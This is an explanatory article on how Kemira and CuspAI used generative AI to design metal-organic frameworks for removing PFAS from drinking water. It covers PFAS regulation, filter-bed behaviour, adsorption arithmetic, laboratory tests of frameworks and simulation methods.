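# Kemira and CuspAI's use of generative AI to design materials that remove PFAS from water

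## PFAS in drinking water and the filters that remove it

On 21 May 2026, the Finnish water-treatment company Kemira and the British AI company CuspAI announced that they had used generative AI to design new materials for removing PFAS, or "forever chemicals", from drinking water and industrial process water. According to Kemira's *New AI-Designed Materials Show Promising Potential to Remove "Forever Chemicals"* (2026), the search covered about 300 trillion possible structures, and about 20 designs are going on to further development. The designs are metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals, and Kemira hopes they will lead to something more selective and longer-lasting than activated carbon, today's leading treatment.

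### The chemicals

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are a group of thousands of synthetic chemicals that have fluorine atoms along a carbon chain where an ordinary organic molecule would have hydrogen. Industry has used them since the 1940s, and their uses include firefighting foam, non-stick pans, rainproof clothing and chip manufacturing. They are both useful and persistent because the carbon-fluorine bond is one of the strongest in organic chemistry, and because the fluorine atoms pack closely enough around the chain to keep other molecules away from the carbon. Microbes can barely break them down, and the chlorine that waterworks use as a disinfectant leaves them intact. Some of the more complicated PFAS partly degrade, but only into simpler PFAS. Waterworks therefore have to remove the molecules from the water whole.

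When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits for six PFAS in drinking water in 2024, it found that exposure to them could cause liver damage, low birth weight and a higher risk of certain cancers, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's (2026) summary of the rulemaking.

Kemira and CuspAI targeted three of these six: PFOS, PFBS and GenX. PFOS has a chain of eight fully fluorinated carbon atoms with a sulfonate group (a sulfur atom and three oxygens) at one end. PFBS has the same end group on a chain of four carbon atoms. GenX, whose chemical name is abbreviated HFPO-DA, has six carbon atoms, with an oxygen atom interrupting the chain and a carboxylate group, the group found in vinegar, at one end. Manufacturers adopted PFBS and GenX largely as substitutes for longer PFAS that they were phasing out.

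In water at ordinary pH, all three molecules have lost a hydrogen ion, leaving one negative charge on the end group. Each therefore has a head that mixes readily with water and a fluorinated tail that does not. The length of the tail and the charge on the head explain nearly everything about how a filter catches or misses them.

### Legal limits in December 2026

The limits differ a good deal between the three molecules, and between the United States and the European Union.

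| | PFOS | PFBS | GenX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon atoms | 8 | 4 | 6, with an oxygen in the chain |
| Charged end group | sulfonate | sulfonate | carboxylate |
| US limit, 2024 rule | 4 parts per trillion | none of its own; counts in a mixture index | 10 parts per trillion; also counts in the index |
| EPA's proposal of May 2026 | keep; up to two more years to comply | withdraw the index | withdraw the limit and the index |
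| On the EU's list of 20 PFAS | yes | yes | no |

A part per trillion in water is about one nanogram per litre. The mixture index, which EPA calls a hazard index, adds up four PFAS after dividing each by a level that the agency considered safe. With concentrations in parts per trillion it is

GenX/10 + PFHxS/10 + PFNA/10 + PFBS/2,000,

where PFHxS and PFNA are two further PFAS, and the total for a mixture of two or more of them must not exceed 1. Water with 5 parts per trillion of GenX and 1,000 of PFBS would be exactly at the limit. PFBS thus weighs two hundred times less than GenX in the sum, and a water supply with PFBS and nothing else has no federal limit to meet.

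In May 2025 EPA said it would withdraw the limits for everything except PFOS and PFOA, a close relative of PFOS with a carboxylate end group, but it has not yet done so. According to the timeline in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*, EPA first asked the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to strike out those limits in September 2025. Utilities and industry were already challenging the rule there. The court refused in January 2026 because the merits were not clear enough for a summary decision, and in March it also refused to set that part of the case aside. On 18 May 2026 EPA began the slower process of rulemaking by proposing two rules. One would withdraw the mixture index and the individual limits for GenX, PFHxS and PFNA. The other would keep the limits of 4 parts per trillion for PFOS and PFOA but let water systems ask for two more years,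 until 2031, to meet them.

EPA's reason for the withdrawal is procedural. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, the agency first decides, after public comment, that a substance needs regulating, and then proposes a limit for a second round of comment. In 2023 EPA published the preliminary decision and the proposed limit together. In *Rescission of Regulatory Determinations and Removal of Related Provisions for Four PFAS* (2026), EPA argues that this was unlawful and that the limits must be withdrawn for that reason alone. The argument matters because the Act also forbids revisions that weaken health protection. Twenty-six Democratic senators wrote in August that the proposals broke the Act and had no scientific justification. EPA says in its *Proposed PFAS Rescission Rule* that it will reconsider these PFAS after the withdrawal, and that the outcome could be stricter.

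Public comment on both proposals closed on 20 July, and the appeals court heard oral argument in the older case on 18 September. EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026), last updated in October, still describes both as proposals, and *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (Jones, 2026) reports that neither was final on 21 November. The 2024 limits are therefore still law, and systems must comply by April 2029. Many systems have work to do before then. In the federal monitoring data that Jones cites, 1,147 of 10,129 public water systems had at least one sample average above 4 parts per trillion for PFOS or PFOA. Those systems serve about 54.7 million people, though not all of them will have drunk water at that level.

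The European Union's Drinking Water Directive sets two limits on groups of PFAS, which have applied since 12 January 2026, according to the European Commission. One is 0.1 micrograms per litre, or 100 parts per trillion, for the sum of 20 listed PFAS. The other is 0.5 micrograms per litre for all PFAS combined. Member states can use either limit or both, and can add stricter ones. The list, in an annex to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/2184* (2020), consists of ten carboxylic and ten sulfonic acids with four to thirteen carbon atoms. It includes PFOS and PFBS but not GenX.

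GenX counts towards the total for all PFAS, but no laboratory method measures that total exactly. The European Commission's *Technical guidelines regarding methods of analysis* (2024) recommend three approximations. One is to oxidise the sample and measure the carboxylic acids that form, but the Commission notes that PFAS with an oxygen in the chain do not turn into those acids. GenX has such an oxygen. In a country that relies only on the sum of 20 PFAS, no EU limit covers GenX.

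The American rule is much stricter on PFOS than the EU's. Water with 50 parts per trillion of PFOS and no other PFAS meets both EU limits but has more than twelve times the American limit of 4 parts per trillion. That limit is also close to the lowest concentration chemists can reliably measure, which averaged about 1.4 parts per trillion in a survey of expert European laboratories that the Commission cites. A filter for American tap water has to reduce PFOS nearly to that concentration and keep it there for months or years.

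### How a filter bed works and why it fails

Waterworks have three established ways of removing PFAS: activated carbon, ion-exchange resin and high-pressure membranes. Membranes let water through but hold back the PFAS. They work well on short PFAS molecules too, but they use a lot of energy and leave concentrated waste water. Carbon and resin are adsorbents, which means that dissolved PFAS molecules stick to their surfaces.

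A carbon filter is a tank of carbon granules, each about a millimetre across. Producers make the granules by heating coal, wood or coconut shell until it is full of pores, which give each gram roughly a thousand square metres of internal surface. Water takes perhaps ten or twenty minutes to flow down through the granules. PFAS stick to the carbon mainly because of their fluorinated tails. Water molecules bind to one another far more strongly than to these tails, so energy falls when a tail leaves the water and lies flat against the carbon.

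At first the top few centimetres of the carbon bed catch almost all the PFAS. As that layer fills up, the zone where adsorption happens moves down, and the water at the outlet stays clean for a long time. Breakthrough occurs when the leading edge of this zone reaches the bottom and PFAS begin to appear in the treated water. This happens well before the bed is full, and it determines when the operator has to change the carbon. Many plants run two tanks in series so that the second catches what the first lets through. When the first is exhausted, the operator refills it and swaps the order.

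Engineers express the life of a filter bed in bed volumes, the volume of water treated divided by the volume of the adsorbent. The number depends heavily on the length of the PFAS chain. In *Sorption of Perfluorinated Surfactants on Sediments* (2006), Higgins and Luthy measured how PFAS divide between water and river or lake sediment. They found that each additional fluorinated carbon raised the ratio of PFAS on the sediment to PFAS in the water by a factor of three to four. PFOS has four more fluorinated carbons than PFBS, so its ratio would be roughly 100 to 250 times as high. The factors are different for activated carbon, but it also holds longer PFAS more strongly, so short PFAS reach the outlet first. Longer PFAS arriving later push the short ones off the surface, and for a while the treated water can contain more PFBS than the untreated water.

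PFAS also compete with other substances in the water for space on the carbon. The main competitor is natural organic matter, the brownish residue of decayed plants, which rivers and many wells carry at a few milligrams per litre. A litre of water with 20 nanograms of PFOS and 2 milligrams of organic matter contains 100,000 times more organic matter than PFOS by weight. The smaller organic molecules occupy the same sites as PFAS, while the larger ones lodge in the pore openings and block access to empty sites. As a result, a carbon bed that works well with clean laboratory water can wear out quickly when it treats river water.

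Ion-exchange resins attract the charged head of the PFAS molecule. They are plastic beads with positively charged groups fixed to them, each holding a loose chloride ion. A PFAS ion replaces the chloride, and its tail then settles against the plastic. Because resins attract both the head and the tail, they tend to remove short-chain sulfonates such as PFBS better than carbon does. They also need only a few minutes' contact with the water, which allows smaller tanks. GenX, which has a carboxylate head, usually passes through the resin sooner than these sulfonates. Sulfate, nitrate and organic matter are also negatively charged and compete with PFAS for the same groups. By volume, resin costs several times as much as carbon.

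*Removal of per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFASs) in a full-scale drinking water treatment plant* (Belkouteb et al., 2020) reports that new carbon filters in the Swedish city of Uppsala removed 92 to 100 percent of the PFAS. In old filters, with up to 357 days of service and about 29,000 bed volumes treated, removal ranged from 7 to 100 percent. An old filter may still remove one PFAS well while barely removing another, so the operator has to judge it by the regulated PFAS it removes worst. *Ion Exchange Resin for PFAS Removal and Pilot Test Comparison to GAC* (Woodard, Berry and Newman, 2017) compares resin and carbon side by side on groundwater from a former air force base in New Hampshire. The resin treated more than eight times as many bed volumes as the carbon before the treated water exceeded 70 parts per trillion, the EPA's advisory level at the time. The comparison might come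 out differently at today's much stricter limit of 4 parts per trillion.

The water utility in Wilmington, North Carolina, draws from a river downstream of the factory that made GenX. It spent roughly $45 million on carbon filters that it started up in 2022, and running them costs several million dollars a year, much of it for fresh carbon. EPA estimated that its 2024 rule would cost about $1.5 billion a year nationwide.

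Operators can send spent carbon to a furnace, where heat of 800 °C or more drives off what the pores have collected, and then reuse it with some fresh carbon added to replace losses. The plant has to destroy the PFAS that pass into the furnace gas. Resin that has caught PFAS mostly goes to an incinerator or a landfill after one use, because washing it clean takes brine mixed with solvent and leaves waste that needs treatment. In *Kemira Strengthens Circular Water Solutions Amid Rising PFAS Regulations* (Faulkner, 2026), Tuia Pohjolainen-Hiltunen, who runs Kemira's water business, describes reactivation as a way to use carbon several times and lower its lifetime cost. Kemira sells reactivation, so she has a commercial interest in it, but any new material will still have to compete on price with carbon that a utility buys once and uses repeatedly.

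### Affinity and capacity

The simplest formula for how much an adsorbent takes up is the Langmuir isotherm. It assumes that the surface has a fixed number of identical sites, that each site holds one molecule, and that the molecules do not affect each other. Then

q = qmax·K·C/(1 + K·C),

where C is the concentration in the water, q is the amount held per gram of adsorbent once things have settled, qmax is the capacity (the amount held when every site is full) and K says how tightly a site binds. At a concentration of 1/K half the sites are full. In very dilute water K·C is tiny compared with 1, the denominator drops out, and what remains is a straight line:

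q ≈ qmax·K·C.

The slope of this line, qmax·K, is the affinity at trace levels.

If one cubic metre of adsorbent, weighing 500 kilograms, treats 100,000 cubic metres of water with 20 nanograms of PFOS per litre, it has treated 100,000 bed volumes, more than three times as many as the old filters in Uppsala had. With ten minutes' contact, this takes just under two years. The water contains 2 grams of PFOS (100 million litres × 20 nanograms). If the bed catches all of it, each gram of adsorbent holds 4 micrograms. An adsorbent with a capacity of 100 milligrams per gram, which is not unusual, would have filled one in 25,000 of its adsorption sites.

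So the bed never comes near its capacity. To hold 4 micrograms per gram at a concentration of 20 nanograms per litre, a material needs a slope, qmax·K, of at least 200 litres per gram. Suppose one hypothetical material has a capacity of 1,000 milligrams per gram but binds weakly, with a K of 0.01 litres per milligram. Its slope is 10 litres per gram, and it would be exhausted after 5,000 bed volumes. A second material can hold only 50 milligrams per gram but has a K of 4 litres per milligram, so its slope is 200 litres per gram and it lasts for the full 100,000 bed volumes. In a laboratory test with a gram of PFOS per litre, the first material would take up about 900 milligrams per gram and the second 50, so anyone who relied on that test would choose the material that is exhausted 20 times sooner.

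The product of capacity and binding strength, K, is what matters here, but in practice there is much more to gain from improving K. A solid can hold at most a few times its own weight, whereas K grows exponentially with the binding energy. At room temperature, an extra 6 kilojoules per mole or so, roughly a quarter of the energy of a hydrogen bond, makes K ten times larger. It is therefore reasonable to look for better adsorbents by designing the pore around the molecule, since a small improvement in fit can greatly increase K.

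If natural organic matter at concentration Cn competes for the same sites with binding strength Kn, the denominator of the formula becomes 1 + K·C + Kn·Cn. When Kn·Cn is 9, PFOS uptake falls to a tenth, and the bed that would have lasted for 100,000 bed volumes lasts for 10,000. A material with pores too narrow for most organic matter would avoid some of this loss.

The formula is an idealisation that treats all adsorption sites as identical. The sites on real activated carbon vary, and the best ones fill first, so extrapolating from measurements at high concentration can give badly wrong results at parts per trillion. The formula also leaves out how fast molecules get into the pores, and a strong adsorbent that works slowly will still let PFAS through if the water passes too quickly.

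### Adsorbents made to a design

Activated carbon has pores of every width and shape, in an arrangement nobody designed. Chemists have tried to improve on it by designing the binding site, and one result is the cyclodextrin polymer. Beta-cyclodextrin, which manufacturers obtain from starch, is a ring of seven sugar units with a water-repelling cavity somewhat under a nanometre wide. A PFAS tail fits inside the cavity. The ring dissolves in water, so chemists link many rings into an insoluble solid. Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *β-Cyclodextrin Polymer Network Sequesters Perfluorooctanoic Acid at Environmentally Relevant Concentrations*, used a fluorinated linker and reduced PFOA from 1,000 parts per trillion to less than 10. Humic acid, a common form of natural organic matter, did not foul the polymer, and they could reuse it after washing out the PFOA with methanol. A company, Cyclopure,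 now sells filter material based on this chemistry, so a new material from Kemira would not be the first designed adsorbent for PFAS and would have to outperform cyclodextrin polymers as well as carbon.

A metal-organic framework, or MOF, is a porous crystal made of metal-containing nodes joined by stiff organic molecules called linkers. Each node is either a single metal ion or a small cluster of metal and oxygen atoms. The pattern in which nodes and linkers connect is called the net. In UiO-66, one of the best-known frameworks, each node contains six zirconium atoms and the linker is terephthalate, which is also an ingredient of polyester bottles. Because the same pore repeats throughout the crystal, a chemist can change every pore in the same way by swapping the linker for a longer one, or for one with a charged or fluorinated side group. Many frameworks have more internal surface per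 gram than activated carbon. Susumu Kitagawa, Richard Robson and Omar Yaghi received the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for developing these materials. Kemira estimates that nodes, linkers and nets could be combined into hundreds of trillions of frameworks, of which chemists have made only a tiny fraction.

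## Laboratory tests of metal-organic frameworks on PFAS

Chemists have tried only a small share of the known frameworks on PFAS, nearly always in batch tests. They add a few milligrams of the framework, as a fine powder, to a tube of water containing a known amount of PFAS and shake it. They then separate out the powder and measure how much PFAS remains in the water. The uptake is the amount of PFAS removed from the water divided by the weight of the powder. To find out whether the powder is reusable, they wash the PFAS off, usually with methanol plus some salt or acid, and repeat the test.

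### The first tests

The early work used frameworks that chemists had developed for other purposes. MIL-101 has chromium or iron in its nodes and the same linker as UiO-66, terephthalate, but its cages are about 3 nanometres across, more than twice the length of a PFOS molecule. In *Understanding the Adsorption of PFOA*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2015) added groups that attract negative ions to the chromium version. When they attached the groups to the finished crystal, it took up about 780 milligrams of PFOA per gram within an hour. It took up only about 490 when they added the groups before assembling the crystal, because the groups obstructed the pore openings.

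In *Metal–organic framework sorbents for the removal of perfluorinated compounds* (2018), Sini, Bourgeois and colleagues studied UiO-66 and made a second version with fluorine in place of hydrogen on the linker. They expected the fluorinated tails of PFAS to stick better to a fluorinated surface.

A year later, *Probing the Sorption of Perfluorooctanesulfonate Using Mesoporous Metal−Organic Frameworks from Aqueous Solutions* (Barpaga, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) compared how chromium and iron versions of MIL-101 take up PFOS from deionised water. The chromium version worked about twice as fast, though Barpaga and colleagues extrapolated that it would still have needed about 125 hours to finish. A carbon control took up almost nothing in 15 hours. The solution contained about 5 grams of PFOS per litre, more than a billion times the American limit for drinking water. Barpaga and colleagues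 chose this concentration to saturate the materials, and they warn that it makes PFOS molecules clump together with their heads facing outwards, which changes how they interact with a surface. The control was also an unusual carbon, an activated form of acetylene black, which is ordinarily a soot with few pores, so the result may not hold for the carbon used in waterworks.

### NU-1000 and PFBS

NU-1000 was the first framework to do well on short PFAS such as PFBS, which carbon holds worst. It has zirconium nodes like those of UiO-66, but an important difference is that its linkers don't fill every position on them. Each node in UiO-66 is full with twelve linkers, while each node in NU-1000 has only eight, and water and hydroxide, which other molecules can displace, occupy the remaining positions. The linkers in NU-1000 are also much larger, and the crystal has channels about 3.3 and 1.3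 nanometres wide.

Li, Alomari and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Removal of Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances from Water*, shook 10 milligrams of NU-1000 in 50 millilitres of water containing 100 parts per million (100,000 parts per billion) of PFBS. The framework took up 404 milligrams per gram, and uptake was complete by their first measurement, at one minute. Commercial granular and powdered carbons took up about a hundredth as much under the same conditions. The standard test lasted half an hour, and PFAS need many hours to reach the middle of a carbon granule. But powdered carbon fills faster, so the short test alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Unlike the PFBS figure, the uptake they report for PFOS, 622 milligrams per gram, cannot be right for the conditions they state, because the tube contained only 500 milligrams of PFOS for each gram of framework.

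The researchers used the same powder five times, washing off the PFBS between uses with a mixture of methanol and dilute hydrochloric acid. Each time, it removed 96 to 100 percent of the PFBS from water containing 10 parts per million. They also tested it on groundwater from four US Air Force bases, which contained 19 to 258 parts per billion of PFAS. It removed 75 to 98 percent of the total PFAS within ten minutes, but it removed noticeably less of the short-chain PFAS in the two saltiest samples.

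*A review of removal of per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances* (2025) describes weaker results from a comparison in other groundwater. NU-1000 removed 58 percent of 21 negatively charged PFAS, and UiO-66 removed 2 percent of them. The zinc framework ZIF-8 removed less than 10 percent of all PFAS in the water.

### Tests since 2024

Frameworks made over the next few years took up much more PFOA. *Exceptionally High Perfluorooctanoic Acid Uptake in Water by a Zirconium-Based Metal–Organic Framework* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a new framework, PCN-999, in which some zirconium nodes are joined in pairs. It took up 1,089 milligrams of PFOA per gram, more than its own weight, from water that still contained 3,911 parts per million of PFOA at the end of the test. After ten rounds of washing and reuse, it kept about 94 percent of its capacity. It also worked on shorter and longer PFAS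 with a carboxylate head, but it held PFBS poorly.

In *Ultrafast Capture of Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances from Water*, Marugán-Benito, Gil-San-Millan and colleagues (2026) tested MIP-206, a zirconium framework with channels up to 2.6 nanometres wide, and MIP-206-OH, a variant with hydroxyl groups on the channel walls. Both removed 100 parts per million of PFOA from water in 30 seconds. MIP-206 had a capacity of 395 milligrams per gram, and MIP-206-OH had a capacity of 1,758 milligrams per gram.

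Fewer studies have tested GenX, and their results disagree. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Roles of carbon chain and functional group of perfluoroalkyl acids*, tested chromium MIL-101 on five PFAS, one at a time. By number of molecules, it held more GenX than any of the other four, at 156 micromoles per gram (about 50 milligrams) compared with 145 for PFOS. They attribute this to GenX's branched shape and to the oxygen in its chain, which can form hydrogen bonds. But when Ilić, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Trace Adsorptive Removal of PFAS from Water*, mixed GenX with PFOS and PFOA, UiO-66 and its relatives held little GenX. In most of the materials, the two longer molecules displaced it as they filled the available sites. Polluted rivers rarely contain GenX alone, so the mixture test is more relevant.

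The most recent test used an iron framework made from two cheap ingredients, iron chloride and terephthalic acid. Yang and Yu (2026), in *Rapid and Reversible Capture of PFOS from Complex Water Matrices*, added 5 parts per million of PFOS to six kinds of water. The framework removed 99.2 percent of the PFOS from ultrapure water, more than 96 percent from tap water and groundwater, and 88.3 percent from a simulated sample of water polluted with firefighting foam.

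The table gives the conditions of these tests, with concentrations in parts per billion. The American limit for PFOS is 0.004 parts per billion.

| Framework | PFAS | Starting concentration | Water | Time to level off | Reuse cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-101, chromium (Barpaga and colleagues) | PFOS | 5,000,000 | deionised | about 125 hours (extrapolated) | none |
| NU-1000 (Li and colleagues) | PFBS | 100,000 | laboratory solution | under 1 minute | 5 |
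| PCN-999 (Liang and colleagues) | PFOA | 100,000 to 5,000,000 | laboratory solution | 12 hours | 10 |
| MIP-206-OH (Marugán-Benito and colleagues) | PFOA | 100,000 | laboratory solution | 30 seconds | 5 |
| Iron terephthalate (Yang and Yu) | PFOS | 5,000 | six kinds, including tap and ground | 95 percent in 30 minutes | 7 |
| MIL-101, chromium (Guo and colleagues) | nine PFAS | 114 in total | polluted groundwater | 24 hours allowed | 3 |
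| UiO-66 and variants (Ilić and colleagues) | up to eleven PFAS | 2 to 100 each | ultrapure | 3 minutes for UiO-66 | 5 |

### How a framework holds a PFAS molecule

PFAS heads are negatively charged, so a positively charged framework attracts them. Most of these frameworks are positive in acidic water and negative in alkaline water. The chromium MIL-101 that Guo and colleagues made changes sign at pH 6.85, and its uptake of all five PFAS fell as they raised the pH from 4 to 10. The iron framework of Yang and Yu changes sign at pH 6.2. It took up about 630 milligrams of PFOS per gram at pH 6 but only 150 at pH 11. Tap water usually has a pH between 7 and 8.5, so this attraction would help a filter less than a laboratory test at pH 5 suggests.

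The head can also bind directly to the metal in the node. Li and colleagues found that the infrared signal of the hydroxide on NU-1000's nodes disappeared once the framework took up PFBS, which suggests that PFBS had replaced the hydroxide. They then tested UiO-66, ZIF-8 and the magnesium framework MOF-74, whose pores they considered wide enough for PFBS but whose nodes have no hydroxide that it could replace. None of the three took up a measurable amount in 30 minutes.

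The most direct evidence comes from PCN-999. Liang and colleagues soaked single crystals in PFOA solution for ten days and located the molecules by X-ray diffraction. Each double node had eight PFOA molecules attached by their heads, while the ordinary nodes had none. These bound molecules account for only about a third of the highest uptake, and Liang and colleagues think the rest attach to PFOA already in place. If so, much of that capacity depends on a high concentration of PFOA and would be of no use in water with a few parts per trillion.

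Frameworks that bind PFAS at their metal nodes favor certain head groups, but which ones is still hard to predict. NU-1000 preferentially binds sulfonates such as PFBS. PCN-999 preferentially binds carboxylates, even though it also contains zirconium nodes of the same kind as those in NU-1000, which one would expect to bind PFBS. In iron frameworks, too, PFOA can displace water from the node and bind there, but not under alkaline conditions, according to *Review of Recent Computational Research on the Adsorption of PFASs* (2024).

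The water-repelling effect acts on the tail, much as it does in carbon. Li and colleagues point out that NU-1000 takes up a greater weight of PFOS than of PFBS, but this is weak evidence of the effect because a PFOS molecule is heavier. Each node held fewer molecules of PFOS (2.5) than of PFBS (2.8). Their groundwater tests are stronger evidence. Dissolved salts, which compete for the nodes, reduced the removal of short PFAS much more than that of long ones, as expected if the long tails provide a second way to bind.

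Fluorine on the linker helps in some cases. Ilić and colleagues compared ordinary UiO-66 with a fluorinated version at about 50 parts per billion. The fluorinated version held about 40 percent more PFOS but 44 percent less PFOA. Adding a thin water-repellent silicone coating improved its performance on all the PFAS they tested.

Pore width mostly affects how fast a framework removes PFAS. Marugán-Benito and colleagues also tested DUT-67, a framework with similar zirconium nodes but narrower pores. In 30 minutes it removed only 45 percent as much PFOA as MIP-206 removed in 30 seconds. The openings in UiO-66, about 0.6 to 0.7 nanometres wide, are too narrow for most PFAS to enter. Ilić and colleagues conclude that the molecules stick to the outside of the particles and that pores are not essential.

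This may also explain why UiO-66 failed completely in Li and colleagues' tests but worked in Ilić and colleagues' tests. Ilić and colleagues estimate that the outside of the particles can hold only about 0.8 milligrams of PFOA per gram. At 100 parts per billion, that is enough to remove most of the PFOA from the water. At 100 parts per million, with the dose that Li and colleagues used for NU-1000, it would lower the concentration by less than 0.2 percent, too small a change to notice.

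### Low concentrations and real water

High PFAS capacity at parts per million is a poor guide to performance in more dilute water. The clearest example is MIP-206-OH, which has more than four times the PFOA capacity of plain MIP-206. When Marugán-Benito and colleagues lowered the concentration to 250 parts per billion of each of a range of carboxylates, plain MIP-206 performed better. They suspect that water molecules occupy the hydroxyl groups of MIP-206-OH when PFAS is scarce. Both frameworks held the short carboxylates poorly, but MIP-206 removed 92 and 97 percent of the two longest.

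In dilute water, performance depends on the affinity, qmax·K. The hypothetical filter bed in the previous section needed an affinity of 200 litres per gram to treat 100,000 bed volumes. The curves that Ilić and colleagues fitted to their measurements give about 22 litres per gram for PFOA on UiO-66 and 35 for PFOS on the coated, fluorinated version, their best combination. A bed with an affinity of 35 would last for about 17,500 bed volumes, even in ultrapure water.

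Ilić and colleagues call their frameworks comparable to activated carbon. At 50 parts per billion, the ratio of PFOA on the solid to PFOA in the water was between 4 and 12 litres per gram for their four best frameworks. Published values for three activated carbons run from about 6 to 129 litres per gram. This puts the frameworks at the low end of the carbon range, although the carbon figures come from other experiments.

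The iron framework looks better. In Yang and Yu's test in ultrapure water, 40 parts per billion of PFOS remained in the water and each gram of framework held 16.5 milligrams, a ratio of about 410 litres per gram. That ratio would be ample for the imaginary bed if it stayed the same down to parts per trillion. But 40 parts per billion is 10,000 times the American limit, and Yang and Yu say they have not shown treatment to drinking-water levels.

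The results in other kinds of water were also worse than the percentages suggest. Removal of 96 percent, the lower bound for tap water and groundwater, corresponds to a ratio of 80 litres per gram, a fifth of the value in ultrapure water. For the imitation firefighting-foam water, with 88.3 percent removal, the ratio is 25 litres per gram. A filter's life depends on this ratio, so a drop from 99 to 88 percent removal in a laboratory tube could mean that a filter bed lasts a sixteenth as long.

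Natural organic matter, the main source of interference for carbon, seems to affect this framework less. Humic acid at 50 milligrams per litre reduced the framework's uptake by about 9 percent, compared with 64 percent for carbon, although the carbon figure comes from an earlier study. Among the dissolved salts, phosphate reduced uptake the most, by about 45 percent, but at a concentration far above that of ordinary water.

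The effect of salts depends on the framework. Calcium or magnesium cut the removal of PFOA by MIP-206-OH to about 50 percent, and sulfate cut it to about 30 percent, at concentrations that overlap with those in hard tap water. Plain MIP-206 was unaffected. For chromium MIL-101, Guo and colleagues found that calcium increased uptake, probably by bridging the framework and the PFAS.

Guo and colleagues also tested equal doses of chromium MIL-101 and powdered activated carbon side by side in groundwater from near a fluorochemical plant in central China. The framework removed about 75 percent of the PFAS, and the carbon removed about 10 percent. I would trust the comparison more than the absolute figures, but would interpret both cautiously.

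At the stated dose, removing 75 percent of the PFAS would mean an uptake of about 107 milligrams per gram. This is more than the uptake measured for any single PFAS at saturation, so some of the stated quantities must be wrong.

The comparisons with ion-exchange resin use published capacities. Li and colleagues cite 40 to 170 milligrams per gram for commercial carbons and resins, but these figures show little about how resin and NU-1000 would compare at concentrations of parts per trillion.

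Ilić and colleagues used the lowest starting concentration in any of these tests, 2 parts per billion of each PFAS. Their instrument was reliable only down to 5 parts per trillion, so the test could not have shown that the water met the American PFOS limit of 4 parts per trillion, even if all the PFOS had been removed.

### Stability in water and release of metal

Many frameworks are unsuitable for water treatment because water attacks the bonds between metal and linker. MOF-5, a zinc framework, breaks down even in moist air, and the copper framework HKUST-1 slowly degrades in water. Chromium MIL-101 is more stable than either, as *Nanofused Hierarchically Porous MIL-101(Cr) for Enhanced Methyl Orange Removal* notes. Li and colleagues reviewed the frameworks that others had tried on PFAS before 2021 and found that most had limited stability in water and recovered only partly after washing.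 This was one reason they chose zirconium, which binds strongly to the linker's oxygen atoms.

The zirconium frameworks have held up well so far, but only in short tests, and a filter material would have to last for months or years. NU-1000 lost about 6 percent of its internal surface area over five cycles. PCN-999 kept its crystal structure after 24 hours in water and in hydrochloric acid at pH 1.

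X-ray diffraction, the usual check, shows whether the crystal is still ordered but can miss small amounts of dissolved metal. Yang and Yu therefore measured the iron directly and found 29 to 45 micrograms per litre in the treated water, below the EU's reference value of 200 for drinking water. If every litre carried away that much, the hypothetical bed would lose roughly 2.5 to 4 percent of its iron over 100,000 bed volumes. Washing and reuse did more harm. After seven cycles, the framework had lost 9 percent of its internal surface area, and PFOS removal had dropped from 99.2 to 85.8 percent. A chromium framework would need the same measurement before use in drinking water treatment, since chromium is a health concern and the United States limits it to 100 micrograms per litre.

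## Predicting by simulation whether a framework will hold PFAS

Making and testing a single framework can take weeks, so researchers use simulation to decide which ones are worth making. A computer can rank thousands of frameworks from their crystal structures alone. For carbon dioxide in well-studied frameworks, the best predictions are now about as accurate as laboratory measurements. Predictions for PFAS in water are much less accurate, and the published screening studies leave out most of the water.

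### From a crystal structure to an estimate of uptake

A simulation starts from a file with the position of every atom in the unit cell, the smallest block that repeats through the crystal. The positions usually come from X-ray diffraction. Researchers then have to delete leftover solvent from the pores in the file before adding other molecules.

The next ingredient is a force field, a formula or trained model that gives the energy of a set of atoms and the forces between them. In a classical force field, two atoms at a distance r contribute

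U = 4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶] + q₁q₂/(4πε₀r).

The part in brackets describes a steep repulsion when the atoms overlap and a weak attraction slightly further out. ε sets the depth of the attraction, and σ is the distance at which the two cancel. The last term is the electrical force between the charges q₁ and q₂. Most screening studies take ε and σ from the Universal Force Field (UFF), a 1992 set of values for the whole periodic table. UFF is fast, but chemical bonds can't form or break in such simulations, so they can't model what probably happens in NU-1000, where the head of a PFBS molecule replaces hydroxide on the metal node.

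The computer predicts uptake by Monte Carlo sampling. It tries millions of random changes, each inserting, removing or moving a molecule, and accepts or rejects each one according to the change in energy, so that every arrangement appears as often as it would at the chosen temperature and pressure. The predicted uptake is the average number of molecules in the pores.

When the pollutant is very dilute, a shortcut called Widom insertion is enough. The computer puts one molecule at a random position in the empty framework, notes its energy U, takes it out and tries again, perhaps 100,000 times. For a rigid molecule, the average gives the Henry coefficient

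K_H = ⟨exp(−U/RT)⟩/(ρRT),

where ρ is the density of the framework, R the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. K_H is the slope of uptake against pressure when the pores are almost empty, so it does for a gas what the affinity, qmax·K, does for a dissolved substance. Because of the exponential, a few snug positions decide the result. At 25 °C, a position with an energy of −60 kilojoules per mole counts about 30 billion times as much as one where the molecule feels nothing. The method also places molecules in pores that they could never enter, so researchers have to check the width of the openings separately.

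Molecular dynamics simulates how molecules move by calculating the force on every atom, moving the atoms forward by about a femtosecond (a millionth of a nanosecond) and repeating. Ilić and colleagues simulated 25 nanoseconds of PFOA and PFOS adsorbing on UiO-66. The adsorption did not centre on a single cavity, which fits their conclusion from laboratory tests that the molecules stick to the outside of the particles. A 30-second laboratory test lasts about a billion times as long as that simulation, so molecular dynamics cannot simulate a filter filling up.

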